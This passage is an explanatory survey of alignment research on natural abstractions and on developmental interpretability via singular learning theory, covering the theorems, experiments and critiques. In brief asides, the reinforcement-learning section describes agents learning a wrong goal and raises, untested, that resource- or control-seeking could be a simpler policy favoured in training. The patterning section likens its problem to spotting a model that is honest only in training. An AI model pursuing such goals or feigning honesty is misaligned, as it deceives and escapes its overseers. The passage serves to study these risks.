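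In an earlier, more instructive experiment, Wentworth had looked for an agent inside a set of equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. He defined an agent very simply, as a system that contains a certain kind of probabilistic model. The calculation was extremely unstable because the definition left too much undetermined. Wentworth concluded that the definition was missing some constraints that people rely on without noticing. For example, we expect the variables in an agent's model to correspond to real things around it. Explaining that correspondence is a problem about abstraction, so the failed experiment gave him a specific reason to work on abstraction.

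### The 2023 critique

In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critical assessment of the program. Several of the program's results lacked formal proofs, so Chan wrote one for the Telephone Theorem and Lang wrote one for another result.

They criticized the program's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods, including the lack of experiments. This last criticism was hard for Wentworth to answer because he had said from the start that the hypothesis needed empirical tests, and no theorem about idealized systems can show that real minds share concepts. The two experiments of 2022 did not answer it either, since nobody else could examine them.

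Chan and his coauthors also pointed out that the theorems were about infinite limits, whereas real abstractions involve finite systems. In the telephone game, the surviving information is perfectly conserved only in the limit of an infinitely long line. A real line has perhaps twenty players, and the message arrives partly garbled. Wentworth completely agreed and said he had been working on this as a major focus for the previous couple of months.

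Another objection was that the results did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions, which someone searching a network for the concept of a tree needs to know. Wentworth deliberately made his mathematics independent of the encoding. He pointed out that describing an individual variable differently, such as by giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, does not change what information it shares with other variables. This makes the theorems more general but less useful as a guide to the inside of a network. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still lists the question of which representations are natural as one of the main unsolved problems.

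### Natural latents

Work on the problem of infinite limits went better. By late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had developed natural latents, which work for finite systems, tolerate approximation and apply to any probabilistic model. A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that is not observed directly but helps explain the observations in a model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent variable Λ natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

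The first is mediation. Once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

The second is redundancy. Either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, and we can measure the error in bits. Mediation holds to within ε if

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,

where I is the amount of information that each observation gives about the other when we already know Λ. Redundancy holds to within ε if

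H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observation.

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips, X₂ the other 500, and Λ the probability p of heads. If we know p, the first half tells us nothing more about the second, so mediation holds exactly. The share of heads in 500 flips has a typical error of

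√(p(1 − p)/500),

which is at most about 0.022. Either half therefore reveals the bias to within about 0.02, and redundancy holds approximately.

We have to round the bias to express that error in bits, because no finite number of flips can determine all its decimal places. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the bias rounded to the nearest tenth has about 3.4 bits of uncertainty before any flips are seen. Seeing one half of the flips reduces this to about 0.5 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is near a rounding boundary, since 0.449 rounds to 0.4 and 0.451 rounds to 0.5. Coarser rounding would make the rounded value easier to recover from either half, but it would also leave out more of the information about the exact bias that the two halves share, so mediation would be less accurate.

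Whether the bias is a natural latent also depends on how we group the flips. It is approximately one over two large batches, but not over individual flips, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

Some related observations have no natural latent. A father's height helps to predict his son's, but no quantity that we could calculate exactly from either height alone would explain the whole relationship. By contrast, we can measure nearly the same temperature in any region of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, knowing the details of one region barely helps us to predict another. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires much of the world to resemble the gas, and only observation can show how much of it does.

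### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if a latent Λ satisfies mediation and a latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The two latents need not come from the same model.

To see why, suppose we know Λ but are still unsure about Λ′. We could learn Λ′ by looking at X₁. Since X₂ also determines Λ′, we would then have learned something new about X₂. But mediation means that once we know Λ, we can't learn anything new about X₂ from X₁. So Λ must already determine Λ′. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

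Wentworth and Lorell check this with two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Let Λ be the bias again, and let Λ′ be whether most of the first batch came up heads. The first batch settles this exactly, and the second predicts it with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore says that the bias determines the majority to within

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is correct but about three times looser than it needs to be.

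The application to translation involves two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. For example, if temperature is a natural latent over two regions of a gas, any alien physicist whose theory fully explains how the regions are related must have a concept from which the temperature can be calculated, perhaps along with much else.

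They also prove that this guarantee requires the redundancy condition, which says that Alice's latent can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if it can be recovered from X₁ alone. Bob could equally well use X₂, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from X₂ alone as well.

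The theorem makes three assumptions about the agents:

- They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
- They agree on how to divide that part of the world into X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent fully explains the relationship between X₁ and X₂.

All three are doubtful for a person and an advanced AI. An AI that knows more than we do will make different predictions, although the difference may be small for ordinary objects that we both predict well. It may also divide the world differently. And it is hard to check whether activations in a trained network fully explain a relationship, because nothing marks which of them correspond to Λ.

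Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. If Bob has memorized the motion of every molecule in one region, he has the temperature only in the sense that someone could calculate it from his data. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard.

They do give an informal reason to expect Bob to store the temperature itself. A natural latent contains no more information than it needs to satisfy mediation, so a system that can pass on only limited information has an incentive to use it. A theorem to this effect would connect the mathematics much more closely to neural networks. In 2023 Wentworth hoped for a "grand theorem" of this kind, showing that certain structures inside a trained system tend to match the natural abstractions around it.

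### Image generators and what came after

While developing natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell tried out their ideas on simple simulations, including the Game of Life again, the Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbors) and equations for chemicals that react as they spread. But they spent most of their time talking through examples. One was a rigid object simulated in several ways, for instance as a set of connected particles or as a grid whose cells light up wherever the object is. A good theory of abstraction should find the same object in both simulations, even though no single number in one corresponds to a single number in the other.

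In late 2023 they moved on to Stable Diffusion, a large network that generates pictures. Their image editor was based on the idea that if natural latents matched human concepts, changing one inside the network should change something in the picture that a person would recognize. They hoped to learn from the editor's users.

They chose images over text because they wanted to study patterns in the physical world. Text consists of words that people chose, so a link between "human" and "dog" inside a language model may be a fact about writing rather than about humans and dogs. Some readers objected that text also reflects the structure of the world, in a cleaner form than pixels do.

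Wentworth later said that the failed editor had worked about as well as the 2022 experiment on handwritten digits, but that he and Lorell had raised their standard. The earlier experiment only had to move something in the image in a natural way, whereas the editor was supposed to make specific changes, such as moving one person's head. The program's most encouraging experiment and its most disappointing one may therefore have had similar results. Without published measurements, other people can't judge whether those results were encouraging or disappointing.

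In 2024 they also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate fluids at several scales have to choose by hand which summaries to pass from one scale to the next, and a successful theory would let them find those summaries automatically. The work produced nothing notable. The 2025 paper tests its theorem on the coin calculation and includes no experiment on a trained network.

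By the end of 2025, natural latents were no longer Wentworth and Lorell's main focus. *The Plan − 2025 Update* divides the remaining work into two parts. One part is about the physical world and what makes some abstractions suit a system better than others. Natural latents belong to this part but leave much of it unsolved. For example, they might show that voltage and current are the right variables for describing a circuit, but they would not give the law that relates the two. They also don't show how to generate realistic detail from a summary.

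In the other part, which is about minds, researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of the real world, find out how each represents its input, and look for similarities. This is very close to the convergence experiment Wentworth proposed in 2021, except that he now wants real data instead of a simulation. He describes this part as much more open than the other.

### Evidence from other researchers' networks

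Wentworth and Lorell rely mostly on other people's observations as evidence that concepts converge. One is that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but weaker evidence that machines share them, because human brains have a common design.

They also cite research that found many human-recognizable concepts inside neural networks. This evidence bears more directly on AI, but the source of the concepts is uncertain. A language model might learn the human concept of a tree because the world makes it the natural one, or because it was trained on text by people who use it. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to networks trained on photographs, since people decide what to photograph. Wentworth's 2021 plan to train networks on simulated worlds would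 have avoided this problem.

Developers can often merge two networks into one that works, which suggests that the two represent things in compatible ways. But developers often merge models adapted from the same base model. Those models may be compatible because of their shared origin, even if separately trained networks would not be.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues, is the broadest evidence that supporters of natural abstractions cite. It suggests that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. An overview of the field titled *Natural abstractions* lists the paper among the agenda's outputs, along with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, and estimates that the agenda has between one and ten full-time researchers.

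The hypothesis would lead us to expect similar representations, but the theorem is not about them. Researchers commonly compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same inputs as alike. Two networks could both treat two photographs of dogs as alike, perhaps because both respond to fur texture, without either having a variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy.

The theorem's conclusion can also hold for two networks with a low similarity score. Both could contain the temperature of a gas, one as a single activation and the other scrambled across thousands. Under the theorem, this counts as successful translation, because each version is a function of the other. But the networks might score badly on a comparison of their activations, because whatever else they represent would dominate it. A similarity score therefore doesn't confirm the theorem's conditions if it is high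 or refute its conclusion if it is low.

In a direct test, researchers would first choose two parts of a scene, such as the left and right halves of a picture of a bicycle. They would then look inside one network for a variable that they could recover from either half and that accounted for the relationship between the halves. It would probably have to include more than the color of the frame, since the halves also share a size, a style and a direction of light. If they found such a variable, they could check whether a second network contained it. Finding the variable is the difficult step, and the image editor also depended on it.

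### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis is loose enough that some apparent failures would not count against it. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two learning systems with the same goals that are identical except for their cameras. One camera is color and the other is black-and-white, so only the first system learns the concept of blue. A supporter would probably attribute this to the cameras rather than conclude that blue is an unnatural concept. But if supporters can explain every missing concept by a difference in observations, they need to say in advance how similar two systems must be before they expect them to share concepts.

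The translation theorem is more precise here because it applies only to observations that both agents predict equally well. It doesn't cover color, for example, if one system can't see color. This condition also limits how far the theorem applies to AI, since a machine's senses may be very different from ours.

The concepts that matter most for alignment may be the hardest cases. In the comments on the 2025 update, a reader argued that love, humor and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, and may be less natural for an AI with a different design. A supporter could reply that an AI needs some concept of love to predict what people do, just as it needs a concept of temperature to predict how a gas behaves. But predicting how people act on their values is different from extending those values to new questions as people would after long reflection.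 The reader thought that extending them this way depends heavily on the design of the human mind.

The same reader thought that Wentworth had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and that natural latents grouped together things that are importantly different. Many observations of a particular tree share information because they are of one object that persists through time, whereas the category "tree" covers many separate objects that resemble one another. Wentworth and Lorell have used natural latents for both, but the theory works best for the gas and the coin, each of which is a single system with one hidden quantity.

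## Developmental interpretability: measuring how structure forms during training

Wentworth and Lorell looked for a suitable variable inside a fully trained network, with little success. Researchers in developmental interpretability instead measure a network throughout training and try to detect when new structure forms. They use mathematics from Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT).

Nobody knew at first whether this mathematics applied to real networks, so experiments were part of the plan. In its first progress report, about four months after launching, Timaeus named two main uncertainties. The first was whether SLT is useful in deep learning, which depended on whether researchers could estimate the theory's central quantities in large networks and whether its predictions held for realistic models. The second was whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions. Some evidence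 already existed, since the first two papers Timaeus listed were mostly finished before it launched.

### Why many parameter settings give the same function

A tiny network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b outputs abx. Any a and b whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, give the same output, 6x. Large networks have much more of this freedom. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Statisticians call such models singular. Much of classical statistics doesn't apply to them because it assumes that different parameters always give different functions.

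SLT measures this freedom as the volume of parameter settings around a trained solution w* whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and in the simplest cases it is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings work almost as well and the solution takes less information to specify. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) informally describes the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

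Two losses with a single parameter, w, show how this works. If the loss is w², a tolerance of ε allows every w between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second loss is flatter near its minimum, so its interval is ten times as long and its solution counts as simpler.

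In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, each parameter adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2. In a neural network, λ can be far smaller. The network above has two parameters, but if the right answer is 6x, only changes to the product ab affect the loss, so its λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

### How free energy trades fit against complexity

A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the parameters a probability, instead of choosing one setting, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss.

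To compare two solutions, we need the total probability of the region around each. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum contribute little. The rest have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total weight is roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest free energy. The first term of the free energy penalizes a poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. A simple solution with a slightly worse fit can therefore hold most of the probability while data are scarce, then lose it as the amount of data grows. Watanabe proved a more exact formula, which adds smaller terms.

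Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. The two have equal free energy when

0.001 × n = 5 × ln n,

which happens near n = 54,500. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 10 and the extra complexity costs 46, so nearly all the probability is on the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 and the complexity costs 58. The change is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm. Just 5,000 examples past the crossing point, the odds already favor the complex solution by about 90 to 1.

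This sudden switch is a Bayesian phase transition. The founders of developmental interpretability hoped that similar transitions happen when gradient descent trains a network, so that changes in λ would show when new structure forms.

### Estimating the LLC

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the trained parameters w* and measuring how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ × (E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Here E is an average over disturbed settings w, and β is usually 1/ln n. To generate the settings, researchers start at w* and take small gradient steps with added noise, plus a pull back toward w* that keeps the search local. A setting's probability is proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), so it falls as the loss rises. For the loss w², the average rise in loss under this distribution is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so the formula gives 1/4.

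Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear activation functions. These are the most realistic networks whose true values are known, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so those runs could not be told apart by their loss. Nobody knows the true λ of an image classifier, so only comparisons between similar networks are informative.

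The theory behind the estimate assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, which researchers can't confirm and which is unlikely in the middle of training. If the noisy search finds weights with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can even be negative. The result also depends on the step size, the number of steps and the strength of the pull. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), which studies networks that suddenly start to generalize, had to tune these settings to keep the calculation numerically stable. Its step sizes ranged from 0.0005 to 0.003 and its runs from 400 to 2,000 steps. A stable estimate may still be wrong, and researchers can't check it directly when the true value is unknown.

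### Pentagons and hexagons

The first detailed test used a network small enough to analyze by hand. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in its best arrangements the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. A pentagon represents only five of the inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

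Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and the LLC of these arrangements exactly. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon fixes three more parameters, two for the direction and length of the sixth arrow and one for its bias, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC.

The free energy formula predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. The researchers sampled from the actual Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets at each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700. This was a demanding test because the theory gave a specific number in advance.

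They then trained the same network by gradient descent. The loss stayed level for long periods while the network was near one of the polygons they had identified, then dropped suddenly to the next level, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that every such jump in training has a corresponding Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two.

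Not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in gradient descent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although this was the clearest of the Bayesian transitions. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability to a distant region at once, but gradient descent has to move there step by step and may meet a barrier of high loss on the way. Chen and colleagues wrote that the two kinds of transition are not necessarily related.

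### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) then studied two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on varied text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression, in which it had to predict the output for a new input after seeing several input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule.

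They estimated the LLC throughout training and drew a boundary wherever its curve briefly leveled off, which divided each model's training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the models' behavior and structure during each stage.

| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
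| Language | 6,500–8,500 | The first part of the induction circuit began to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | The circuit was completed and the model began to learn from its context |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many of its normalization weights fell to zero |
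| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The induction circuit lets a transformer continue a repeated phrase. It consists of attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. When a text contains "the cat" and later "the", heads in the first layer record which token came before each position, and heads in the second layer use this record to find "cat" and predict it again. Other researchers had already described the circuit, so Hoogland and colleagues could look for its formation during training.

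They compared the LLC with measures based on the Hessian, the standard description of how a loss surface curves. The Hessian can't distinguish a direction where the loss rises like w⁴ from one where it doesn't rise at all. In the regression model, Hessian measures showed no clear stage boundaries.

The match between stages and structure is suggestive, but the researchers drew the stage boundaries first and then tried a range of measures to explain them, which made it easier to find a change for most stages. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the LLC and development are linked, and leave establishing a cause to later work.

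In the worked example above and in the toy network, each transition increases λ, but the LLC fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth. This doesn't contradict the formula, because a fall in λ at a constant loss would also lower the free energy. But no theory of how networks develop had predicted these simplifications, and Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of them an open problem.

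After these results, Timaeus considered both of its uncertainties much reduced. It cited the accurate estimates for deep linear networks as evidence that SLT is useful. It also said that phase transitions occur in the toy network, and that the changes in the transformers were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. It therefore began to speak of "developmental stages", and expected enough important structure to form in such stages for the approach to be viable. This revision responded to the evidence, but it also weakened the original claim, because a gradual change is harder to detect than a sudden jump and fits more possible observations.

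### Measuring one attention head at a time

A single LLC for a whole network can show that something changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) calculated separate LLCs for parts of a language model. To measure one attention head, they disturbed only that head's weights and held the rest fixed. They could also replace the usual training text with other data, such as computer code, to measure how much of the head's structure was relevant to that data.

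The researchers grouped the model's 16 heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the groups matched the functions that other methods had identified. In the second layer, heads with low LLCs followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Heads with high LLCs had memorized many multigrams, which are common combinations of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent.

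Two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They tested this by ablation, which means disabling the head and checking which predictions got worse. Predictions worsened most in passages with more punctuation and special characters.

The same approach led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described. They measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the values measured for the first layer's multigram heads fell unusually far on this text, although ablation had suggested that these heads had the same function throughout. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to support second-layer heads, which could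 then handle more complex multigrams.

The researchers used nested brackets to test their hypothesis. One head in the second layer specialized in closing brackets. When they removed only the information it received from the first layer's multigram heads, the model got worse at nested brackets, and this effect first appeared at about the point in training they expected. For brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. Because the hypothesis came from the LLC and an independent method confirmed it, this result is better evidence for the measure than a match with known circuits would be.

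Wang and colleagues could not check their LLC estimates for a transformer and did not claim that the values were accurate. But they thought there was reason to trust the ranking, meaning that a head with a higher estimate does have a higher LLC.

### Scaling to billions of parameters

All of these networks were tiny by commercial standards. In its report on 2024, Timaeus said that it had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters, and it thought this settled its main concerns about whether the methods were practical. It dealt with memory limits by spreading the work over many processors, as developers do in training. It had expected larger models to need many more samples, but a few hundred were often enough for consistent results. To make the results less sensitive to the choice of settings, it borrowed a technique from ordinary training that adapts the step size for each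 parameter.

This addresses the practical part of the first uncertainty better than the scientific part. Consistent measurements show that the calculation is stable, but nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model. Timaeus said it had not yet shown that the methods would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that they would make AI safer.

The same report describes an experiment that used the free energy formula to explain which of two methods a network learns. Small transformers learned in-context regression from a fixed collection of tasks. Those trained on few tasks memorized them, while those trained on many learned a general method. With an intermediate number, they first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorization. Memorization fits the training tasks better but is more complex, and its measured LLC grew with the number of tasks. According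 to Timaeus, the general method appears first because it is simpler, and memorization replaces it once the better fit outweighs the extra complexity.

### Susceptibilities and influence functions

In 2025 the researchers began to ask how particular pieces of training data affect particular parts of a network. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an influence such as a magnetic field. They used it to describe how strongly a network responds to a small change in its training data.

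Let h be the share of some new kind of text in the data, and let φ be the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. The head's susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over disturbed networks and ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the usual data. The second form makes this practical. Nobody has to retrain the network, because the disturbed copies already used to estimate the LLC are enough.

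Researchers can calculate the same quantity for a single token. Suppose that disturbances to a head which raise the overall loss also make a certain token less likely. The head was probably helping to predict that token, and the susceptibility is negative. If such disturbances make the token more likely, the head was probably suppressing it, and the susceptibility is positive. (Baker and colleagues first subtract each head's average.)

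They applied this to the 3-million-parameter language model, with 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and looked for the main patterns in the results. A single pattern accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The method still separated the induction circuit from the other heads, using patterns that accounted for very little of the variation. Baker and colleagues also compared each token's susceptibility with two baselines, the model's loss on the token and the effect of disabling the head. The correlations were very small, so susceptibilities measure something different from either baseline. The small correlations alone don't show that this difference is useful, and the induction circuit was already known.

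A later comparison used a more independent baseline, the features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a network's activations into parts people can often recognize. In 2026 Andrew Gordon and colleagues at Timaeus grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter language model. Half of the groups matched features that an autoencoder had found in a related 70-million-parameter model. Two very different methods therefore found much of the same structure, though it is unclear what the unmatched half represents.

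Bayesian influence functions, which researchers including Hoogland introduced in 2025, are similar to susceptibilities but measure how data affects a model's predictions rather than its internal parts. An influence function estimates how much a training example affects a particular prediction. The classical version requires inverting the Hessian, which takes a lot of computation for a large network and doesn't work when the loss is flat in many directions. The Bayesian version avoids this by checking whether the loss on the training example and the loss on the prediction rise and fall together across perturbed copies of the network.

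### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities show how a change in data affects a network's structure, researchers can try to work backward from the structure they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the forward relation as

Δμ = χ Δh,

where Δh is a small change in the data and Δμ is the resulting change in a list of structural measurements. To get a desired Δμ, they calculate

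Δh = χ⁺ Δμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. It gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect.

Their first target was the induction circuit. They identified the tokens most closely tied to it and multiplied those tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models with each setting. With a multiplier of 0, the circuit barely formed. With 2 or 4, it formed earlier than in normal training. Models trained normally usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The method picked out the right tokens, but someone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed them, since they were mostly repetitions.

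The second experiment was harder to predict by common sense. The researchers trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets. The two rules differ on strings such as "))((", which the researchers left out of training and used as a test. A model that checks nesting gets all of these strings right, while a model that only counts brackets gets them all wrong.

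Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of models that had learned each rule. Two kinds of string stood out, and the researchers generated more of both. "Almost nested" strings would be correct if not for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and tend to have more closing than opening brackets along the way. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them gave the models no direct evidence about which rule was right. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

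| Training data | Average accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

As predicted, the "almost nested" strings made the nesting rule more complex to represent, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also had the predicted effect on behavior, but they did not change the LLC as intended. Wang and Murfet had meant them to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered the LLC of both rules, with a larger drop for the nesting rule. The changes to the data may have been too large for the equation, which holds only for very small changes.

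This experiment is stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the researchers intervened instead of only observing, and chose between two rules that training accuracy can't distinguish. Telling an honest model from one that is honest only in training is a similar problem. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their models and tasks were small, that susceptibilities take a lot of computation to estimate, and that the link between these measurements and safety needs more study. They also needed examples of models that had learned each rule, which would be harder to get if one of the rules were a dangerous goal that nobody had seen.

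### Stages in reinforcement learning

SLT originally covered models that predict data. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended it to agents that act for reward. They replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. They proved that a version of the free energy formula still holds under certain conditions. These are met if, for example, the environment responds deterministically to actions and the model can represent an optimal policy.

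Based on the theory, they expected agents to first learn simple behavior with high regret and later move in jumps to more complex behavior with low regret. They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, similar to but simpler than the mazes Turner's team had studied. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the rest.

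The agents passed through three main stages. In the first, they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the second, they headed for the top-left corner but passed through the cheese if it was on the way. In the third, they went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average LLC was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. It dropped sharply at the transitions while the LLC rose.

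The prediction succeeded, though under favorable conditions. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced two transitions, and with some other settings the middle stage never appeared. In the third stage, the LLC also fell gradually in every run while the agent's behavior hardly changed.

They see a warning for alignment in the second stage. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have seemed competent whenever the cheese was in the corner, but it would have been pursuing the wrong goal. In the Bayesian theory, a simpler policy with the wrong goal can beat the intended one if

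Δλ > (n/ln n) × ΔG,

where Δλ is how much more complex the intended policy is and ΔG is how much lower its regret is. More training makes this harder to satisfy, but if the two policies perform almost equally well in training, the simpler one could win for a very long time. Elliott and colleagues suggest that seeking resources or control might be such a policy, because one general strategy could be simpler than many strategies tailored to different tasks. They have not tested this.

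### Does SLT explain generalization?

Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize, that is, why they do well on inputs they have not seen. The free energy formula shows that a Bayesian learner favors solutions with a low λ among those that fit the data equally well. Whether those solutions generalize depends on how the architecture turns parameters into functions. If wildly irregular functions took up most of the parameter space, SLT would apply just as well, but the learner would favor those functions and make bad predictions. SLT takes the architecture as given, so it does not explain why ordinary networks favor the kind of function that suits real data. Skalse also objected that the main theorems are about the limit of unlimited data, where most reasonable learners do well anyway.

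Supporters of SLT can accept much of this and still find the theory useful. Alignment researchers often need to know which of several well-fitting solutions training will produce, and they can investigate this by measuring λ in the actual network, without explaining why the architecture favors that solution. The bracket experiment is an example, but it also supports Skalse's point, because most models trained on the original data learned to count, which is the wrong solution if the designer wanted them to learn nesting. The formula describes the limit of unlimited data, but Chen and colleagues found it accurate for the toy network at a few hundred examples. Nobody has made a comparable check on a large model.

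Timaeus also took up the question Skalse had raised. In early 2024 it announced work on the "geometry of program synthesis" to study inductive biases, the tendencies that make a network more likely to learn some solutions than others. A successful theory would connect λ to the length of the program a network implements, and so explain why a low λ should correspond to simple, regular functions.

A separate worry is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. A Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from a random start. The theory's n counts examples, but a network in training may see the same example many times. Wang and Murfet call the match between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling a hypothesis, not a theorem. They cite 2021 work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found evidence that gradient descent reaches a given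 solution about as often as Bayesian sampling would. They also point out that their own interventions, designed with Bayesian theory, had the predicted effects on networks trained by gradient descent. The missing transition from pentagon to hexagon shows that the match is imperfect, and Elliott and colleagues still call the exact relationship an open challenge.

The LLC describes the loss surface around a network, regardless of how training produced that network. Researchers can therefore use it to detect stages of training or compare attention heads even if gradient descent is a poor Bayesian sampler. But to predict which solution training will reach, or to choose data that lead to a safer one, they need gradient descent to behave like Bayesian sampling.

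## Whether the experiments tested the theories

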